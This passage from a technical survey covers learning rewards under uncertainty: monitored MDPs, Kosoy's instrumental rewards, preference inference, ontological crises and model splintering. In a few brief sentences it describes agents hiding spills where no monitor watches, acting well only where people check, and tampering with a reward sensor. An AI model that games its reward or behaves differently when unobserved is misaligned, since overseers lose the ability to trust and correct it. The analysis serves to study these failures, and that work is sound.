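Under an independent prior, $P(R \mid T)$ is the same for every $T$, so the sum equals $P(R)$ whatever the data. Under a correlated prior, the belief can change, but only within the range of values that $P(R \mid T)$ takes across the different $T$. The delivery robot with correlated beliefs assigns probability 0.8 to the owner minding if the ground is soft and 0.2 if it is firm. Its overall belief is a weighted average of these two numbers, so driving alone cannot move it above 0.8 or below 0.2. To move outside that range, the robot needs another kind of evidence, such as the owner saying whether they mind.

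### Reward-free exploration

One branch of the theory treats the agent's uncertainty about rewards as fully independent of its uncertainty about dynamics. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves through an unknown environment and sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. The same data must work for any reward function.

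For each state, the algorithm treats reaching that state as the whole task and learns a policy that gets there as often as possible. It then uses these policies to collect transitions from all over the environment. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability, because their occupancy is too low to affect any policy's value much. The agent thus learns the occupancies in the formula for value and leaves the rewards unspecified.

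Because of this generality, the number of exploration episodes grows with the square of the number of states, whereas it grows roughly linearly when the agent learns to maximize one known reward. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve the same generality with far fewer episodes.

Reward-free exploration suits an agent whose designers will choose a reward later, for reasons that don't depend on what the agent finds. It would not suit the robot on the lawn, because the method treats a spinning wheel as evidence about the ground but not about the reward.

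### Sorting balls by an unknown weight

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies the opposite extreme, in which the dynamics determine the reward completely. In her example, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot can see every ball's colour and position, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. It never receives a reward signal, although it can run an experiment to measure a ball's weight.

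Suppose there are ten balls of equal size, and the robot earns 1 point for each ball in the correct bin. It initially assigns equal probability to gold and silver being the heavier metal. If it sorts by colour straight away, it gets all ten balls right or all ten wrong, so its expected score is 5 points. It can instead first compare a gold ball with a silver one on a balance that is right 90% of the time, but it loses 0.2 points for using it. If it then sorts according to the reading, its expected score is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.2 = 8.8$ points.

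The balance tipping is an ordinary state transition. The robot can learn about the reward from it only because its prior says that if gold is heavier, gold balls belong in the heavy bin. If a designer wrote the prior as a product of two independent factors, one for which metal is heavier and another for which sorting earns points, the robot would learn from the balance which metal is heavier but not where to put the balls.

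| Robot's prior | Sort at once | Weigh once, then sort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward tied to weight | 5 | 8.8 |
| Reward independent of weight | 5 | 4.8 |

The robot with the independent prior therefore never weighs anything.

The robot with the correct prior would weigh more than once if the errors are independent. A second reading doesn't help if the robot always stops after it, since it either agrees with the first or cancels it out. But the robot can keep weighing until one metal is ahead by two readings. This takes about 2.4 weighings on average and gives the right answer 98.8% of the time, for an expected score of about 9.4. Waiting for a lead of three lowers the expected score.

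### A reward that no experiment can reveal

The ball-sorting robot can learn its reward because the two metals behave differently on a balance. Kosoy gives a small example in which the agent has no such evidence. The environment has three states, with rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1, and the agent starts in the state with reward 1/2. It has two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the state with reward 1 and the second to the state with reward 0. Under the other hypothesis, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent knows the reward of every state, but it receives the same observation at every step, so it can never find out which state it is in.

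No data can distinguish the two hypotheses, which imply opposite policies. Everything in the environment is reversible, so the agent isn't in a trap and could correct a mistake at any time if it could detect one.

One might try to turn such a problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by giving the agent its own best guess as a reward. Kosoy calls this the *perceived effective reward*. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, it is

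$$ER(h) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid h],$$

where $s$ is the current state and the average is over everything the agent doesn't know, including the dynamics. Every policy has the same expected return under $ER$ as under the true reward, because averaging a conditional expectation over histories gives back the ordinary expectation. An agent that only wants to maximize expected utility under its prior loses nothing by the substitution.

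The substitution does change the agent's Bayesian regret, which is its expected shortfall against a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start. In the three-state example with even odds, $ER$ is always 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy has an expected return of 5. The reference agent also gets 5 if the score is $ER$, so the regret appears to be zero. Under the true reward, the reference agent gets an expected 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for an expected return of 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. For every policy, the shortfall per step approaches 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

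The discrepancy arises because $ER$ depends on the prior and the history, neither of which includes the reference agent's extra knowledge. Even if the reference agent knows which metal is heavier, it scores only half a point per ball until the history contains evidence. Suppose the ball-sorting robot may use the balance at most once. A reference agent scored by $ER$ would have to lose points on a weighing it doesn't need, and would get 8.8. Scored by the true reward, it would sort the balls at once and get 10. The robot's real regret is 1.2 points, but its regret measured by $ER$ is zero.

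This matters for guarantees that an agent learns, because a bound on regret under $ER$ could hold for an agent that has learned nothing about what it is supposed to value. Kosoy also objects on computational grounds that $ER$ can depend on the entire history, so a general-purpose algorithm that treats it as an ordinary reward may have a much harder problem to solve.

### Rewards defined by observable consequences

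Kosoy's remedy is to restrict what a reward can depend on. In the three-state example, the good and bad states have different rewards but can't be told apart by observation. Kosoy compares this to a donor who cares about an undetectable deity rather than about people in a distant country whose health she could in principle check.

An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of every future sequence of observations under every course of action the agent might follow. Two hidden states that give the same predictions count as one instrumental state. All three states in the example are therefore the same instrumental state, so a reward defined on instrumental states must have the same value in all three.

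An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state. Affine means that it respects mixtures:

$$R(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta') = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta').$$

This is required because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two instrumental states from a lottery between them. If the mixture's reward differed from the lottery's average reward, the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

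The condition rules out some rewards that look harmless. One example involves a device with two buttons. Pressing either one turns on a red or green light, and the device then stops working, so the agent can press only one button. The instrumental states form a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of green for each button. The centre of the square is an even mixture of "both green" and "both red", and also of the two cases in which the buttons differ. If the reward is 1 when both buttons give the same colour and 0 otherwise, no affine function can represent it, because the centre would need the value 1 for the first mixture and 0 for the second. No experiment can estimate this reward either, because the agent can never press both buttons.

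Kosoy proves that affine rewards and experiments correspond exactly. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for each history it might produce. The expected score of any experiment is a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score equals the reward.

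An unbiased estimate can be noisy. With the 90% balance, the robot could estimate the reward for putting a gold ball in the heavy bin as 1.125 when the balance shows gold as heavier and −0.125 when it shows silver as heavier. The average estimate is $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ if gold is heavier and $0.1 \times 1.125 - 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0$ if silver is, which are the true rewards. But each single estimate is wrong, and both lie outside the range of possible rewards.

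The estimate also concerns the state at the *start* of the experiment, and the experiment may destroy that state. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is for paperclips to exist inside a closed box. It uses levers to control a manipulator in the box and hears only faint sounds. Opening a shutter shows it the shape of the metal, but also sends the manipulator into chaotic motion that ruins the shape. The machine should open the shutter occasionally to learn what its levers do, then keep it closed and make paperclips it will never see.

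The framework has trouble with an agent's own destruction. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the formalism represents death as a special observation that repeats forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the client to one that doesn't. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers several repairs, including an outside adviser who steers the agent through irreversible choices, but leaves the proof to future work. It also leaves open how to extend a reward written for one model's states to all instrumental states, a problem related to ontological crises.

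### What the regret bound depends on

Kosoy's bound covers environments like the ball-sorting task, where the agent sees the state but not its value. She fixes how the reward depends on the current state and its observable consequences, so each hypothesis $T$ about the dynamics induces one reward function $R_T$. The agent's uncertainty about the reward is then entirely uncertainty about the dynamics. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, some policy has a regret per step of at most a constant times

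$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\,(D_{\text{MB}}+1)\,(D_{\text{RVO}}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The quantity $\tau$ is the most total reward that an agent can lose by starting in a bad state, even if it plays optimally from there. It is finite only if the environment has no traps. The quantity $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment that estimates a state's reward.

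The other two quantities, from Kosoy's earlier essay *Dimensional regret without resets*, measure the size of the set of induced reward functions. Roughly, $D_{\text{MB}}$ counts the parameters needed to pick out one reward function from the set, and it can be a fraction. $D_{\text{RVO}}$ reflects how many states the agent may have to evaluate before their rewards predict the rest. The ball-sorting robot has only two candidate reward functions, so its $D_{\text{MB}}$ is 0, and knowing the correct bin for one gold ball determines the correct bin for all the others.

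The formula doesn't include the complexity of the dynamics, which affects only a term that shrinks faster as $\gamma$ approaches 1. However, Kosoy warns that this term could be large in realistic problems.

The bound is for a version of posterior sampling in which each episode has a random length and the agent runs the reward-estimation experiment between episodes. Without these experiments, the ball-sorting robot would never use the balance. Under every hypothesis it could draw, the robot would take as known whether gold or silver is heavier, so the best policy would be to sort accordingly and save the 0.2 points by not weighing. It would therefore sort by a guess each time and average 5 points.

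The interludes also explain the cube root in the bound. Short episodes waste time on experiments and long ones delay learning, so the best compromise gives a slower rate than the square root Kosoy obtains when the agent can see its rewards. If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes a thousand times longer, a square-root bound falls by a factor of about 32 and a cube-root bound by a factor of 10, ignoring logarithms.

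### When some rewards are visible

Many agents are in a less extreme position and see their rewards some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. The owner goes out, and the sensors don't cover every room, so the robot sometimes gets no feedback. A spill is still bad at those times.

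A monitored MDP consists of an environment and a separate process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment generates a reward at every step. The monitor shows the agent either this reward or a blank, depending on the monitor's state, such as whether a sensor is on. The agent may receive a negative reward from the monitor for using it. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of the environment's rewards, visible or not, and the monitor's rewards.

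Keeping the two processes separate makes clear that the monitor affects what the agent sees and never how good its behaviour is. Parisi and colleagues consider the alternative of treating a spill as an ordinary action whose penalty comes only when the owner returns home to a wet floor. But the floor may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill water only where the owner won't notice. A robot that treats a missing reward as zero has the same incentive to hide its spills.

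Even if the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions are independent, its uncertainty about the dynamics matters here because it has to learn how the monitor works to find out what the rewards are. Discovering that a button turns on the sensors doesn't change the probability of any reward function, but it lets the agent gather evidence about the rewards.

Standard exploration methods often fail to gather information about rewards that the agent can't always see. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin close to the agent on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has pressed a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are very valuable. It walks to the nearer one, doesn't see its value and so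 has no reason to lower its estimate, and it keeps returning to that coin forever. It doesn't press the button because, if its optimistic beliefs were true, pressing it would only reduce its reward.

Their solution is to explore without using rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and picks the least-tried pair as its next target. If the count is low relative to the logarithm of the elapsed time, it heads for the target. Otherwise it exploits what it knows. To reach its targets, the agent learns a separate function for each one that predicts the discounted number of future visits to it, called the occupancy. It can learn these functions even when it observes no rewards, because it can always observe whether it has visited a target.

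Parisi and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds in which a large coin was worth 1 and distracting coins 0.1. They combined each world with five monitors:

- one that hid non-zero rewards at random half the time
- one that the agent could ask, for a fee of 0.2
- one that a button turned on, at a cost of 0.2 per step
- a group of experts, only one of whom was available at a time
- one that required a correct sequence of costly actions

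Across 100 runs per setting, only their method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor. Pure optimism was the best method when the world was deterministic and all rewards were visible, but it settled on poor policies when half the non-zero rewards were hidden at random.

### Rewards that stay hidden

This method only works if the agent can see every reward under some circumstances. If some rewards are never visible, the agent can't learn them by revisiting their states. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. Among all the reward functions that agree on the visible rewards, the agent assumes the one that gives each permanently hidden reward its lowest possible value, and looks for the best policy under that assumption.

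The difficulty is that an agent can't tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it is pessimistic from the start, it will avoid the places where it might find out. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans with its estimates of the transitions and visible rewards, adds bonuses for uncertainty, and assumes the worst about any reward it hasn't seen. In an "observe" episode, it gets an artificial reward for trying actions whose rewards it has never seen. After $n$ failed attempts to see a reward, this artificial reward is, apart from a general exploration bonus, an upper confidence limit on the chance of seeing it next time,

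$$1 - e^{-\beta/n},$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta = 3$, the limit is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only logarithmically, so the agent spent less and less of its time looking.

One test, called Bottleneck, was a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Several cells had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. A button switched the monitor on and off, and each step with the monitor on reduced the agent's reward by 0.2. The new algorithm learned to turn the monitor off, avoid the snake and the cells with hidden rewards, and go to the chest, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 method kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards because nothing corrected its random initial estimates of their value.

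The new algorithm did better than the 2024 method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. It needed 30% fewer steps on average when it was given the dynamics of the 5% monitor in advance. That reduction directly measures how much of the agent's learning went into those dynamics.

Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first finite bound on the number of steps at which such an agent falls noticeably short of the worst-case optimum. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so reducing the monitor's reliability from 100% to 5% makes the bound 20 times larger. They showed in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $1/\rho$.

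The worst-case treatment holds the transitions fixed and lets each hidden reward take any value in its range, so the agent can't infer hidden rewards from the dynamics. It would be useless for sorting gold and silver balls, because the points for sorting are never visible and the robot would assume the lowest score for every placement, whatever the balance had shown. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function the agent can't rule out, and give never seeing any reward as an example. The sorting problem isn't hopeless for Kosoy's robot, because its prior specifies how weight and reward are related.

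Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead use a link between rewards in states that look alike. They trained a neural network to predict rewards from the ones the agent could see, and let the agent plan with the predictions. They tested this on a robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot gets 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. When the monitor covered only half the room, the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. The network's errors were also almost the same in both, with a ratio of 1.004. This problem is unsolvable by the worst-case definition, since nothing proves that plants in the unmonitored half need water.

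The same generalization failed when the unwatched half also contained cacti, where watering one had an invisible penalty of 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. The ratio of the error in the unwatched half to the error in the watched half rose to about two billion. Rewards in this task stay between −1 and 1, so the ratio was that large mainly because the network's error in the watched half was close to zero. An agent can therefore make almost no errors where people check and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

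To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different starting points. Their method repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy against the worst one, or against the average of the worst five. In a new test with several types of unfamiliar plant, a robot with a single reward model watered one type about four times per episode. The cautious policies watered that type about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more. This caution works only where the models disagree, and all 500 could share the same mistaken assumption about what a resemblance implies.

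### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

The update rule at the start of this section assumed that the probability of the data depends only on the dynamics. That assumption fails if someone with preferences has already acted in the environment. A robot that enters a living room and finds an intact vase beside a busy walkway has seen no reward, statement or human action. But the vase might not be there if the residents didn't care about it.

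Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The robot assumes that a person with an unknown reward function has been acting in the environment for some time before it arrived. For each candidate reward, it works out how likely that person's behaviour was to produce the state $s$ it now sees:

$$P(s \mid R,T) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s} P(\text{history} \mid R,T).$$

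Bayes' rule then gives $P(R,T \mid s) \propto P(R,T)\,P(s \mid R,T)$. Since the likelihood depends on both $R$ and $T$, the robot's beliefs about the reward can change even if its prior treats $R$ and $T$ as independent. In the paper's grid worlds, a robot told only to reach a door walked around a vase on the direct route.

How much the robot can learn from finding the vase standing depends on how likely a resident who didn't care about it would have been to knock it over. Suppose a resident has crossed the room 20 times. A resident who cares about the vase always keeps clear of it. One who doesn't care brushes past it each time, knocking it over with probability 0.1 if it is wobbly and never if it is sturdy. An indifferent resident would therefore leave a wobbly vase standing with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If the robot starts with even odds that the resident cares, finding the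 vase standing raises that probability to 89% if the robot knows the vase is wobbly, but leaves it at 50% if the robot knows the vase is sturdy.

If the robot is unsure about the vase too, with an independent prior and even odds on both questions, its beliefs after seeing the vase are as follows:

| After seeing the intact vase | Resident indifferent | Resident cares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
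| Vase sturdy | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Vase wobbly | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The probability that the resident cares has risen to 64% and now depends on the dynamics, so the robot can learn about the resident's preferences from purely physical observations. If it sees the vase rock when a door slams, the probability rises to 89%. If it finds that someone has glued the vase to the table, the probability falls back to 50%, unless the robot also considers why someone would glue it down.

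The 2019 algorithm required a known transition function and had to account for every possible past, so it was feasible only in small environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the known dynamics with learned models that predict which action and earlier state probably came before a given state. They also used a neural network to learn which features of a state to consider. In the MuJoCo simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill, such as balancing, from a single state sampled from a policy that performed it well.

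Learning the dynamics makes the method usable in larger environments, but any error in the learned model carries over into the inferred preferences. For example, the robot might believe that brushing past the vase knocks it over one time in ten, when the true rate is one in a hundred. At the true rate, an indifferent resident would have left the vase standing 82% of the time. The robot would be 89% confident that the resident cares, when the evidence supports only 55%.

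## Building a joint prior when candidate world models have different states

The examples so far used the same states in every hypothesis. Each of the delivery robot's models contained a depot, a lawn, a path and a door, so its designers could combine any reward function with any transition function. But candidate models can have different states, and a prior over rewards may then have no meaning until one specifies which model's states the rewards are defined on.

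Suppose the designers of a household robot want it to keep a room warm, and they believe that heat is a fluid, as many chemists did around 1800. In their model, the state of the room is the amount of heat fluid in it. More fluid raises the thermometer reading, and it also raises the reward until the room reaches a comfortable level. The robot later finds a model that predicts better, in which heat is the motion of molecules and the state of the room is the position and velocity of about $10^{27}$ of them. The reward function takes an amount of fluid as its input, but the new model contains no fluid.

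A reward function for a model $T$ has the form $R : S_T \times A \to \mathbb{R}$, where $S_T$ is that model's set of states and $A$ the set of actions. If the sets $S_T$ differ, the reward functions for one model aren't even defined on the states of another, so $P(R \mid T)$ can't be the same for every $T$, as independence requires. The designers can still write

$$P(R,T) = P(T)\,P(R \mid T),$$

but they need a separate distribution over rewards for each model. A planner can average the reward within each model, as before, but a mean reward across models no longer exists.

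De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its "ontology", and uses "ontological crisis" for when the agent replaces that model and its goal is no longer defined. Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of an AI meant to make diamonds. Its designers might not know what carbon atoms are made of, or they might know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that such cases are several different problems, some harder than others. One large group concerns granularity, as when a new model replaces a single quantity of heat with many molecules.

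A better model should change what the robot values in some cases but not others, depending on what the robot has discovered. If it learns that heat is molecular motion, it should still want the room as warm as before. But suppose it learns that the stove gives off carbon monoxide, which the old model's states left out. The designers would want the robot to assign a low value to a warm room full of the gas, even though it would have scored that room highly under the old model.

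### Keeping the reward on common ground

The designers can keep a product prior if they define the reward only on things that every model includes. Both models of heat predict thermometer readings, so a reward for a reading of 20 °C makes sense under either, and the designers can specify $P(R)$ and $P(T)$ separately. Refining the model then never changes what the robot values, which is right for the discovery about molecules but not for carbon monoxide, since the gas doesn't affect the thermometer.

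A more ambitious version pools the states of all the rival models into one large model. De Blanc mentions this possibility, but the programmer would still have given utilities (De Blanc's term for rewards) to only some of the states, and the agent would have to extend them to the rest. Pooling the states makes it possible to write down a product prior, but it doesn't determine which probabilities that prior should assign.

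A robot's candidate world models all have to predict readings from the same sensors, so a reward can always be defined on observations. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about events outside the agent, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for those events. For example, the household robot could hold a candle under the thermometer.

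Instrumental reward functions depend on everything the agent could go on to observe. They also have a value in every model, and they are harder to fool because they can depend on what a second thermometer across the room would show. The designers still have to turn a reward for heat fluid into an instrumental one. Kosoy suggests looking for the extension of the original reward that varies least, though several may tie, or favouring extensions that a short computer program can describe. She leaves both ideas for later work. The second would amount to a prior over ways of extending a reward to new states.

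### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc instead translates the reward from the old model's states to the new model's. The programmer writes a utility function for one model that people understand, and a fixed procedure translates it for every other model the agent might adopt, ideally before anyone switches the agent on. The resulting conditional prior $P(R \mid T)$ puts all its probability on a single reward function for each $T$.

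The procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state from each current state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and sensor readings.

The translation is a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. To find $\phi$, the procedure also fits a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes as $\phi^{-1}$ even though it may not be an exact inverse. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply the old dynamics for some action and translate the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts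 for that action. The same should hold with the two models swapped.

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero if two distributions are the same and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The maps minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

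(The printed formula puts the sensor matrices between both maps, which would multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. The version here follows de Blanc's verbal description.)

This expression does not include the utility function. The procedure matches states by how they behave and what the agent senses in them, and that matching then determines the utilities.

### A corridor with an extra square

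In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 anywhere else. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The best result of ten runs was this $\phi$:

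| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 | Translated utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new end squares map to the old end squares, the new middle square splits about evenly between the two old middle squares, and the agent should still stand at the right end. This matches intuition, since a person would say that the agent's goal is the same even though it now seeks the fifth square rather than the fourth.

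The two models match much less closely than the goals do. For example, a step right from new square 2 leads to new square 3. The map translates new square 2 into old square 2, and the old dynamics move the agent to old square 3. The reverse map then sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability 0.283, so the translated model gives the true outcome a probability of only 28%. The fit can't reduce this probability to zero, because the divergence would then be infinite, which is why the reverse map spreads each old middle square over several new ones.

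### Where the map is arbitrary

The right end was an easy goal to translate because the agent's sensors distinguish it from the other squares. Suppose the goal had been to stand on old square 2. The translated utility would be 1 on new square 2 and about 0.5 on the middle square. The 0.5 is an average over two readings of the goal, one that gives the middle square a utility of 1 and one that gives it 0, rather than a measure of partial satisfaction. An agent that could ask its designer which square they meant would need to keep the two readings separate, because applying $\phi$ and then averaging discards the uncertainty that would prompt it to ask.

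De Blanc concedes that, with some stretching, one could argue for standing one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. That square, new square 4, is correct if the designers chose the right end because it was three steps from a power socket they had put at the left end. Neither model contains the designers' reasons, so comparing the models cannot recover them.

The states of two models can sometimes be matched in opposite ways that fit equally well. For example, an agent might be able to turn over a coin in a closed box but never see it. The old model has the states "heads" and "tails", with a utility of 1 for heads. The new model describes the same coin by whether its silver or its copper face is up. Matching heads to either silver or copper gives a total divergence of zero. De Blanc requires that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on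 the names of states, and here the structure is symmetric. The random start of the hill-climbing program would determine which match it returns.

The criterion also gives equal weight to every state and action, including states the agent will rarely visit, so errors in those states can distort the translation of states that matter. Hill-climbing found several local optima in the corridor, and the best of ten runs may not be the best map overall. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous states, time steps of different lengths or new sensors. Kosoy sees no reason why the translated reward should depend only on what the agent could observe, even if the original did.

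The designers could keep the procedure without assuming that it finds the correct answer. They might give the right end of the longer corridor a probability of 0.9 and the square before it 0.1. The agent would head for the right end by default, but it would still have a reason to ask.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong's work concentrates on detecting when a translation is ambiguous. In *technical model refinement formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. One model refines another if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. Let $q$ be the map that forgets the new features, so that it turns a detailed description back into an old one. A "refactoring" of the reward $R$ is any reward $R^*$ on the new features that satisfies

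$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

wherever the old model applied. Elsewhere $R^*$ can take any value. Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, considers the natural refactorings, roughly the simple ones, and says that the refinement splinters the reward if they disagree.

In a sealed room, the reward for heat fluid has at least two natural refactorings in the molecular model: the total energy of the molecules' random motion, and the average energy per molecule, which corresponds to temperature. These rise and fall together as long as the amount of air is fixed, but they can move in opposite directions if the robot can pump air in. If the room starts at 20 °C (293 kelvin) and the robot adds half as much air again at 0 °C (273 kelvin), the total energy rises by 47% while the temperature falls to about 13 °C, ignoring any heat from the pumping itself. A robot rewarded for total energy would therefore pump in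 the freezing air, even though this cools the room.

The refined model could express both versions of the reward, but they differed only when the robot could change the amount of air. An agent can therefore hold an ambiguous reward for a long time without any visible effect. It can also miss the ambiguity if it refines its model in stages. Suppose that in training every rewarded object is a red cube and every other object is a blue egg, and that the first model records only colour. The agent moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently, and it naturally carries the reward over as "red". When it later starts to record shape, "red" is still the natural choice. If the agent had compared the final model directly with the training data, it would have found that "cube" fits equally well. Armstrong recommends making this direct comparison every time.

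When a reward splinters, the agent can ask a person or act cautiously. As one form of caution, Armstrong suggests adding a multiple of $\log Q(e)$ to the reward, where $Q(e)$ is the probability of the situation $e$ in the original environment. With a multiple of 1, a situation a thousand times less likely than a typical one gets about 6.9 points less. This would discourage the robot from filling the room with compressed air, or doing anything else that never occurred in training. Armstrong thinks the penalty is almost certainly too restrictive unless the designers exempt some features, such as the date.

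The weak point is the word "natural". A reward that counts every red object except one newly found cube is also a refactoring, and only a preference for simplicity excludes it. Simplicity depends on the features one starts with, and Armstrong gives no precise measure of it.

Splintering does help with carbon monoxide if the training rooms all had clean air, because "warm" and "warm with breathable air" would then both be natural refactorings of the reward. The new model would leave the robot unsure which of the two it should value, so it would have a reason to ask a person before lighting a stove that gives off the gas.

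### Concepts that survive a change of model

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables (latents). Each agent's latent must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

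Alice wants her latent to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. She can guarantee this if and only if either part alone is enough to determine her latent, a condition called redundancy. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. It is sufficient because anything that can be determined from either part alone is information the parts share, and Bob's latent must determine that information.

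Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, two well-separated portions give almost the same temperature, and their molecules are otherwise nearly independent. A reward that depends only on temperature can therefore be translated into any later model that predicts the same observations and explains what the portions share. When the robot refines its model, it may describe the warm states differently, but the set of warm states stays the same.

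The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, where the majority outcome is nearly always the same in both batches. Seeing the second majority outcome leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, and the theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first to within about 0.12 bits. But a small number of bits means only that translation errors are rare or change probabilities only slightly, and those errors could still occur in the states where mistakes lose the agent the most reward.

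The theorem also has two limitations that matter for a joint prior. First, it requires both models to predict the same observations, but agents often change models because the old one made wrong predictions. For example, models of a four-square corridor and a five-square corridor predict different observations after three steps right from the left end. The theorem therefore applies only to the parts of the world that the old model got right. Second, if the amount of air can vary, each portion of gas reveals the density as well as the temperature. Total energy and temperature then both carry over, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them the designers meant by warmth.

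### Learning the prior from many tasks

The remaining option is to learn the link between rewards and dynamics from examples. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does this by training on many tasks. One network, the encoder, reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a probability distribution $q(m)$ over the short vector $m$ that stands for the task. A decoder then uses $m$ to predict transitions and rewards, including those later in the same training run. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the decoder as a network with two heads, one for transitions and one for rewards. Training maximizes

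$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m)}\big[\log p(\text{trajectory} \mid m)\big] - D\big(q(m)\,\|\,p(m)\big),$$

which favours vectors that predict well and penalizes distributions that move far from the prior $p(m)$. A separate policy network receives the current state and $q(m)$ and learns to act well on average across the tasks.

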